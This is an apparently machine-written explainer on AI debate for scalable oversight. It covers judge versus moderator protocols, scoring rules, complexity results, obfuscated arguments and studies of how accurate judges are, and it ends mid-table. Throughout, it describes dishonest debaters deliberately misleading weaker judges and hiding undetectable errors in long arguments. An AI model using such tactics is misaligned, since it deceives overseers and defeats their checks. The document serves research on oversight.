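# Debate between AI systems with a judge or with a moderator: who decides the final answer

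## Two ways to end a debate between AI systems

AI debate is a family of methods in which two AI systems argue about a question so that a person or a weaker AI model can get a reliable answer. Researchers in AI safety proposed it as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two designs differ in how the debate reaches its final answer. In judge-based debate, a judge reads the arguments and decides which answer is right, so the judge must be able to follow them. In moderator-based debate, the two systems have to agree on an answer and a neutral moderator only records it, so the answer depends almost entirely on the debaters.

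### The oversight problem

Developers steer AI systems largely by human feedback. People judge a model's output, and training pushes the model towards what they approve of. This works only while people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the model can learn by imitating them. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can still recognise a good performance. On the third kind, they cannot judge even a finished answer, because it is too hard to understand without help or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but people may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and then someone has to look for flaws in that criticism too.

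Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asks, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that people can no longer simply check a model's output in some kinds of work, such as complex mathematical proofs and difficult medical diagnoses.

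An overseer can be weaker than the system because she lacks information it has, such as the contents of a document only it has read, or because she has the whole document but can't reason her way through it. Experimenters often create the gap in information, since they only have to hide a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge has to settle a question about a story without access to it, so the debaters have to quote from it. Jiang and colleagues regard a gap in information as a poor stand-in for a gap in ability, because someone who has all the material can still fall for a false argument that is too intricate to follow.

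Researchers can study how to oversee superhuman systems before such systems exist. Bowman and colleagues propose using tasks on which human specialists succeed but laypeople and current AI models fail on their own. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to check whether the oversight worked. In their own trial, people who talked a task through with an unreliable chat assistant did much better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. This result is encouraging, but the models in that trial were still worse than specialists. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, considers it an open question how well oversight works as the gap between overseer and system grows.

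Debate is one approach to this problem. It rests on the idea that an overseer who could not check an answer may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is better. In OpenAI's short post *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compare this to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

### Debaters, judges and moderators

A debate protocol is the set of rules for a debate. It determines how the debaters get their opening answers, whether they may change them later, how many rounds they have and what it returns as the final answer when the rounds are over. The final answer may go to a user who asked the question, or it may be used in training as the signal that rewards or penalises the AI systems. Debate was originally meant for training. Irving and colleagues point out that once the agents have learned to debate well, they can state their answers without debating.

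A debater is an AI system that argues for an answer; some researchers say "consultant" or "expert" instead. Protocols differ in how much freedom they give debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), each debater is assigned a side in some debates, while in others one debater chooses. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the instructions forbid debaters to concede. That rule makes sense when there is a judge, who can then hear the best case for each side until the end. A moderator-based debate cannot use it, because debaters who start with different answers and can't change them will never agree.

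A judge is the person or model that follows the debate and then decides which answer is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, used 507 human participants and several language models as judges. The judge is normally weaker than the debaters, since debate would otherwise have little point.

A moderator is a neutral third party that runs the debate without deciding which answer is right. It gives each debater its turn, asks for their current answers, stops the debate once these match, and records or categorises the agreed answer.

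The two designs have separate origins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate before a judge in 2018 as a safety method. Two agents train against each other and a human decides who won, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The other line of work starts with Du, Li and colleagues (2023), who had several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agreed. Their paper, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, was about reducing mistakes in arithmetic and factual recall, not about supervision. They name the 2018 proposal as the closest earlier work and say the main difference is its use of a human judge.

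"Judge-based" is a common label in this literature, but "moderator-based debate" is a description rather than an established name. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among AI agents and sorted the 151 systems in them by who is responsible for the final output. A judge is responsible in 39.1% of the systems. In 52.3%, the debaters decide collectively, most often by majority vote, and most of these systems don't have the agents debate until they agree. The survey has no moderator-based class, and it uses "moderator" both for the agent that manages the turns and as another word for the judge.

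### The lease example

In an invented example, a tenant asks whether she may end her lease after six months. The contract is long and she is not a lawyer. Debater A answers yes and debater B answers no. Clause 9 lets the tenant leave after six months if she gives notice, but clause 31, many pages later, withdraws that right from anyone who owes rent. The correct answer is yes, if her rent is paid up.

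In a judge-based debate, A opens by quoting clause 9. B quotes clause 31 and says that the tenant has no secure right to leave. A replies that nothing in the question suggests she owes rent. B replies that the question is about the lease, not her current finances, and that under the lease the right can lapse. All their quotations are accurate. The judge, who has no legal training either, must choose yes or no, and even if the judge understands the condition, the verdict can't include it. If the verdict is yes, a tenant in arrears will give notice she has no right to give, and if it is no, a tenant who has paid every month will stay in a flat she could have left.

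Real protocols impose this kind of choice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge is told that the question has a single correct answer and that it must make a decision, and it replies with a debater's name and a degree of confidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge instead assigns a probability to each answer. Probabilities would not solve the problem in the lease case, because a judge who puts 70% on "yes" expresses doubt about which answer is right, whereas the contract is clear but contains a condition.

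A judge can still choose a conditional answer. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, an answer can be a sentence of moderate length, so A could have opened with "yes, if the rent is paid up" and the judge could have picked it. A cannot switch to that answer halfway through, because under their rules a debater that changes its argument admits defeat. A debater therefore has to give the accurate answer in the first round, and the example is hard because neither did.

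In a debate with a moderator, the openings are the same, but both debaters try to find the right answer and may revise their own. A quotes clause 9 and B quotes clause 31. They now disagree only about whether anything elsewhere in the contract limits clause 9. Jiang and colleagues call such a point the crux, meaning a disputed premise, inference or sub-question where the two arguments diverge. A looks at clause 31, accepts that it applies and changes its answer to "yes, if the rent is paid up". Clause 31 was B's only objection to clause 9, so B accepts the same answer. The moderator sees that the answers match, ends the debate and records the result as "conditional".

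This outcome results partly from the absence of a judge and partly from a permissive rule about answers. In the protocol of Jiang and colleagues, each debater may either keep its own answer or adopt the other's at every turn, so A and B could at best agree on "yes" or "no". Du and colleagues ask each model for an updated answer without restricting what it may be. A and B can reach the right answer about the lease only under this looser rule.

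The same design can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose A quotes clause 9 and adds that the wording is perfectly clear, and B, which has never reached clause 31, drops its "no" and agrees. B has capitulated, meaning that it gave up its answer without a good reason. Both debaters now say "yes", the moderator files "yes", and the tenant with unpaid rent gets bad advice. The moderator has made no mistake, since its task was to record the agreement. Du and colleagues saw debates between real models settle on wrong answers in a similar way, with the models confidently agreeing on them.

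A judge decides which answer is right, while a moderator only reports what the debaters agreed. Suppose a debate on question *x* has transcript *h*, and the two debaters end with answers *a* and *b*. A judge-based debate returns *J*(*x*, *h*), the judge's decision after reading the question and all the arguments. A moderator-based debate returns *a* if *a* and *b* are the same answer. The quality of the arguments affects this result only through its effect on the debaters. Two competent judges can therefore return different verdicts on the same debate without either failing in the role. If two moderators return different results from the same debate, at least one of them has misread the record.

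Actual systems can combine features of both. Jiang and colleagues let their debaters work towards agreement, but they still call the third party a judge, and it formally returns the final answer. Their analysis assumes that the judge will almost always adopt an answer on which both debaters agree. To the extent that this holds, their judge acts as a moderator whenever the debaters agree.

If A still says yes and B still says no when the allowed rounds run out, a judge can choose between them as usual. A moderator has no agreed answer to record and no authority to pick one, so a moderator-based protocol also needs a fallback rule that sets in advance what the tenant gets in that case.

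## How a judge's verdict becomes the answer

The rules of a debate determine a good deal before the judge gives a verdict, and each choice in them can change the final answer.

### From the opening answers to the verdict

A debate starts with two answers. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater sees the question and states an answer, and the two may state the same one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the researchers supplied the answers. They took reading questions with four options and kept the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often labelled the best distractor. This let them check whether the judge's verdict was correct, but the method is no use outside an experiment because somebody has to know the right answer beforehand. If the debaters supply the answers, both may be wrong, and then any verdict will be wrong too.

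Making the debaters commit to their answers early also helps the honest one, because a dishonest debater can then no longer change its answer to fit what has already been revealed. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two agents, one honest and one trying to mislead, saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the agents took turns revealing. When the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one, the honest agent won only 74.4%.

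Designers of a debate must also decide who argues for which answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* assigned sides at random, so one debater always had to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues want debaters to choose their own answers, so that the rules don't specifically reward anyone for fooling the judge. They recommend a designated liar only for experiments. If an honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play as well as possible should end up honest.

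Debaters can then speak in turn or simultaneously. Taking turns lets each debater answer the other's last statement, but the order may favour one of them. In the digit game, the honest agent won 90.4% of the time when it went second and 87.4% when it went first. Simultaneous statements remove this asymmetry. Holding a second debate in the reverse order does too, but it doubles the judge's reading. The human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* wrote their openings simultaneously and took turns afterwards. The judge saw neither opening until both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have revealed which one it was.

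These debaters had 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 could be quotations from the story. On average, a round could reveal no more than 1.8% of the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could rely on their wording even if she trusted neither debater. Irving and colleagues argue that debate requires evidence of this kind. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

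The judge may stay silent until the end, as in the basic debate game, or take part. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge gave her initial probabilities for the two answers before either debater had spoken. Between rounds she could ask questions or tell a debater what it still had to prove, and she updated her probabilities where both debaters could see them. This lets the honest debater address her doubts, but it must also help the dishonest one, which learns which of its claims persuade her.

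Debaters can also question each other. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on debates they ran with human debaters and judges to test the 2018 proposal. Some dishonest debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, they added cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know what was said afterward, so if the debater has changed its meaning, the copy is likely to contradict it, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

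Someone also has to decide when the debate ends. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as she felt sure might have chosen Bali after the second statement and Alaska after the third. Irving and colleagues would therefore end the debate only when a debater resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge decides when to stop and loses some of their score for each extension. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, a debater instead gave up a little of its own score to pursue a point further, which discouraged dishonest debaters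 from repeatedly asking the same question.

The verdict can be a choice of winner or a set of probabilities. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". They also want the judge to reward a debater that admits the question can't be settled within the length allowed, provided it can defend that claim against its opponent. Without this condition, a debater could avoid any question by saying it can't be settled.

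### Scoring the judge and the debaters

A judge who reports probabilities needs a reason to report them honestly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* her score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. The researchers ranked the judges by their average score and paid them by the hour, whatever they scored. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gives to its own answer, with no deduction for length.

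Take the lease again, and suppose that the tenant has paid her rent, so that "yes" counts as correct. After the openings, the judge puts 60% on "yes". Another round takes the judge to 80%, and a further round to 82%. Counting extensions from the openings, the scores are:

| The judge stops | Probability of "yes" | Judge | A ("yes") | B ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the openings | 60% | −0.74 | −0.74 | −1.32 |
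| after one more round | 80% | −0.37 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| after two more rounds | 82% | −0.39 | −0.29 | −2.47 |

The last round slightly lowered the judge's score overall. She can't know this in advance because she doesn't know which answer is correct, but she can estimate how much she is likely to learn from another round. At 80% confidence, her expected score is −0.72. If she thinks the next round is equally likely to leave her at 75% or 85%, her expected score improves by only 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 deducted for the round, so she should stop. If she thinks there is one chance in three that it will lower her confidence to 60%, and that otherwise it will raise it to 90%, the improvement is 0.09, so she should continue.

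Under logarithmic scoring, a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks "yes" is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a score of −0.88. If she says 99% instead, she can expect −2.00, because three times in ten she will have given the true answer a probability of 1%.

The debaters' scores include no length penalty because one would encourage a debater that expected to lose to lose faster, perhaps by arguing worse. Irving and colleagues worry that if only winning counts, a debater that is behind should gamble, as a losing Go player does by starting a big fight, and that it might do so by misleading the judge. The debaters' logarithmic scoring rule discourages this because gambling lowers the expected score. If B stands at 20% and tries a trick that would take it to 35% or 5% with equal chances, its expected score falls from −2.32 to −2.92.

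Probabilities also cause problems within the debate. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever estimate is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano too score stated probabilities with a rule that gives the accurate figure the best average score.

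### Why a weaker judge can be right

Having a judge decide the debate would be pointless if a debater that knows more than the judge could persuade her of anything. The hope that it can't rests on the claim behind the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie, because a lie has to fit everything around it. In their example game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, but each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says that the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade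 of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar needs a new story for each such fact, until the dispute comes down to a pixel that the honest player can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

The judge also doesn't have to examine the full case for an answer, which is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and if both debaters choose their statements well, the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of Go can't identify the best opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

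A short debate can settle a count that the judge could never do herself. Suppose that A claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. A has to say how many lie in each half, and answers 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 above, which is false. B points to the upper half. A must then split that claim, say into six primes from 51 to 75 and five from 76 to 100, and B points to the second part. After at most seven such steps, A is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 99 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 99 is 9 times 11. Doubling the range adds only one step, so the debate stays short for much larger counts.

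Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a precise account of how debate extends what a judge can decide. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. On its own, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent offers it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, in which solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If a second agent can object to the solution, the debate reaches a higher class, and each further reply goes one step higher. If the number of statements grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can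 choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate gives the correct answer.

The theorem assumes optimal play, in which each debater has unlimited computing power and always finds the best available statement. In the example, B has to know which half contains the false count, though the judge never does. The theorem also assumes that the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem and that its final check is always right. Human judges are less reliable because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and many questions depend on concepts that a layperson lacks. Irving and colleagues say that these results are only analogies, and that nobody should expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can establish, but not that a debate between real systems will establish it.

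### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter in practice. Barnes and Christiano had their debaters break each argument into steps and then pursue one of them, as in the prime-counting game. Dishonest debaters could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

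Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above it either. One of these claims must be false. An honest opponent who could identify the false claim each time, as the range narrowed, would be able to factor the number. Since he can't, he can say that one of the claims is false but can only guess which.

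If the judge ignores a debater who alleges a mistake without locating it, the liar wins in the RSA case. If she takes such vague allegations seriously, a liar can attack any long and correct argument by saying that there must be an error in it somewhere. The two cases look much the same to her, with one debater trusting a complicated argument and the other doubting it. Almost any step she checks will be right, even in the flawed argument. In an argument of a thousand steps with one error, checking ten random steps finds the error one time in a hundred.

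Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would defeat a debate, since a judge could see that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They are more worried about ordinary questions, and believe they could construct such arguments for every physics problem they were using. In their method, the debater starts from the answer it has to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then does the same for the sub-claim, and so on. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever it likes. It doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

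Cross-examination, payments for continuing and better scoring of probabilities don't help against this problem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if the argument for it is short enough that random checking would find an error, or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if the argument has many errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified in either way.

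One reply was to stop following a single path. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which for a large piece of software would mean explaining why every line works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can check but far too long to write out in a form that a person can check.

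### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues again have the debate follow one path, but B no longer has to find the error. A, the prover, proposes an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. B, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. A answers yes or no, and B states a probability that the correct answer is yes.
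2. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of answers at random according to these probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim.
4. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction that A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. B's payoff is the exact opposite.
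5. A chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. In the last round a human judges what remains, and the protocol compares B's probability with that judgement.

Suppose B gives the main claim a probability of 90%, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply only 50%. If A said "too high", A gains 0.4 on average, before scaling. Rewards grow from round to round, so an honest A that catches B late in the debate more than makes up for earlier losses.

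Obfuscation now gets A very little reward. If A hides one error among a hundred subclaims and neither side knows where it is, B can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one A picks is almost certainly true, so B's probability is off by about one percentage point and A's reward is tiny. B doesn't need to find the error, because A has to show where B's estimates are wrong.

The same move can also work against honest provers. Suppose all hundred subclaims are true and the main claim depends on every one. B can insist that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and conclude that the main claim is false. Each of B's estimates is off by only one percentage point, so A again has hardly anything to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a stability condition. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has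 a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For the hundred subclaims, ρ is 100. It is much lower for the claim that most of 99 published papers support some finding, when 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For that to happen every time, each would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4.

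Given this condition, the paper proves a guarantee for each side. If A can answer all the subquestions and its breakdown is ρ-stable, honest play secures it an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the breakdown, no matter how powerful B is. Whatever strategy A adopts, some B with moderately more computing power can limit A's average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions A answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore be held to about four-fifths of what it could earn by always being right. This limit holds even if A's arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so instability can lead to correct answers being rejected but not to false ones being accepted. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

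The bound on B's size may not be moderate, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims that factor is over a billion, so the proof is useful only if A makes a few subclaims at a time. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the payoffs show whether A is generally right, but a user with one question gets A's answer with no verdict on it, because the human has judged only a fragment. The theory also assumes that A settles on a strategy and B then finds a good response, which training may not achieve. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two models of about a billion parameters each under these rules and did not get honest play, though results from models that small are weak evidence about larger ones.

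### Letting the opponent object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition and replaces the probabilities with a random check. A answers the question, divides it into subclaims and answers each one. A loses at once if these answers do not together imply its main answer. B then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and A also loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise B picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that follow from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. When the debate reaches a single simple claim, a human judges it, and A wins if its answer to that claim was right.

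In the example with 99 papers, A says that 66 support the finding. If most papers don't support it, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and B has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If A had said that 50 of the 99 support the finding, a single false claim would be enough to change the result. B would have to check all 50, so it objects that the argument is too sensitive, and wins.

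A debater that gives the right answer and can support it with a breakdown within the limit always wins. A debater that gives a wrong answer loses each run of the debate with a probability of at least ρ^(−*d*). With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 191 runs have at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. The complete breakdown, with 99 subclaims for each claim, would contain about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

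This result is stronger than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It holds for each question separately, so repeated runs give the user a verdict on the answer to her own question. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate B's best play depends on A's. Finally, B needs to understand only the structure of the argument and doesn't have to know which subclaim is false.

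Neither protocol helps with long arguments in which every step has to hold. Suppose A claims that nothing in a lease of forty clauses limits clause 9. That claim fails if a single clause does, so its sensitivity is 40. A can keep each level below a limit of 4 by dividing the clauses into groups of ten, then into smaller groups, then into single clauses. But if clause 31 does limit clause 9, a run has roughly the same chance of finding it as picking a clause at random, so the debate saves nothing. The opposite claim, that some clause does limit clause 9, is easy to support because A only has to produce that clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give legal argument as an example of reasoning that should be stable. That may be true where a court weighs many pieces of evidence, but contracts often depend on one sentence. For mathematical proofs, which have the same problem, they suggest requiring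 a proof that a computer can verify and leaving the rest to debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no other rules can do much better. Any protocol that uses the human only for judgements needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements to catch a false answer reliably. Further progress would require knowing more about how the judge reaches her judgements, or perhaps making better use of what B can work out.

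Both guarantees depend on the human judging the last small claim correctly, and the newer protocol is especially vulnerable to mistakes there. Because an honest debater never loses under its rules, one loss is enough to show that an answer is wrong. If the judge errs on 1% of these claims, independently each time, an honest debater with the right answer has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 191 runs. Counting the losses would be of limited help, since the honest debater would lose about 1% of its runs and a dishonest one might lose fewer than 3%.

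## How accurate judges are, and what misleads them

The proofs assume a judge who gets the last small claim right. Experiments have to measure how often real judges reach the right answer, and an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Researchers have used two baselines. One is the same judge answering alone. The other is consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge can often ask questions.

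### When the judge cannot see the text

The first clear result in favour of debate came from a study of human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as debaters and judges. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 91% of the debates, the judge began nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

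The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training by human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to people who can't check it. This setup also makes it easier for debate to outperform consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions of the same kind with AI debaters. Model judges who couldn't see the story were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

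Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, including mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate clearly helped compared with a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

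Much of the early gain in judges' accuracy probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. That is useful, but a good search tool could do some of it. The harder case is a judge who has the whole document, such as a lease, and still can't tell what it means.

### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of this harder case. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer and defends it. Another copy, the critic, reads the answer and agrees or disagrees. The weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and all the speeches, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline is a consultancy, which has no critic. The consultant defends its own answer, so the comparison is fairer than one in which half the consultants have to defend a false answer.

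The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the output grid exactly. A program is right if it passes automatic tests, and a puzzle answer is right if it matches the hidden grid. Judges are measured by macro-F1, the average of their separate F1 scores on right and wrong answers. If 70% of the proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

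Debate helped in three of the five pairings:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
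| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances matters more if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. The other two judges tended to accept wrong solutions, but Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct ones when it saw them without comment. An opening statement from the critic made it accept far more of them. A protocol that forces the second debater to disagree would lose this benefit.

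Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge working from the answer alone, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Among transcripts with a correct verdict, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 78%, with or without a critic.

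*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a plainer account of the same experiments, gives one example in which a critic helped the judge and one in which the judge wrongly dismissed the critic's objection. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's code treated the task as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and accepted the code. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes and a sum of three can't exist. The judge checked this itself, traced the case and rejected the code. In the second example, the code failed when the input was zero, and the critic correctly objected. The judge drew up a table of checks that credited the code with a special case for zero that it didn't have, and confidently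 dismissed the objection.

When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 69 to 81, while under debate it stayed at about 83 to 84. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. A better judge can therefore partly replace a critic, at least when the critic is no stronger than the new judge. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also improved consultancy and cut debate's advantage to 7 points, which the researchers regard as the safer estimate for that pairing. The original prompt had told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence, which made it reject too many correct programs.

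Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as one who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If this holds elsewhere, a single independent review would provide most of the benefit of a debate with less computation.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It is also a limited test of whether debate protects the judge from deception, because the critics were free to give their own assessment. Judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a critic with a reason to mislead might have misled them.

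### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether a debate can correct a judge who already believes something false. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flight, one side cited Concorde and the ban on such flights. The other said the government had only paid for research and had found the idea unworkable. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so they couldn't check either claim.

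Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. By design, about half of them held the false view of the general topic. Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

That supports debate less strongly than it first appears to, because the test compares people with their own earlier answers, and the debate group happened to start lower. The final scores alone, 53 right out of 92 against 39 out of 80, differ by an amount that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the judges may have ended up no more accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy also rose by 11 and 4 points in two further groups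 that read debates before discussing them with others, though neither rise was statistically significant.

The model judges already knew most of the answers, so the researchers tested them both with their existing knowledge and with an instruction to hold a true or a false view of the topic. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant after correction.

| Judge | Own view, before → after debate | Instructed view, before → after debate |
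|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | not tested |
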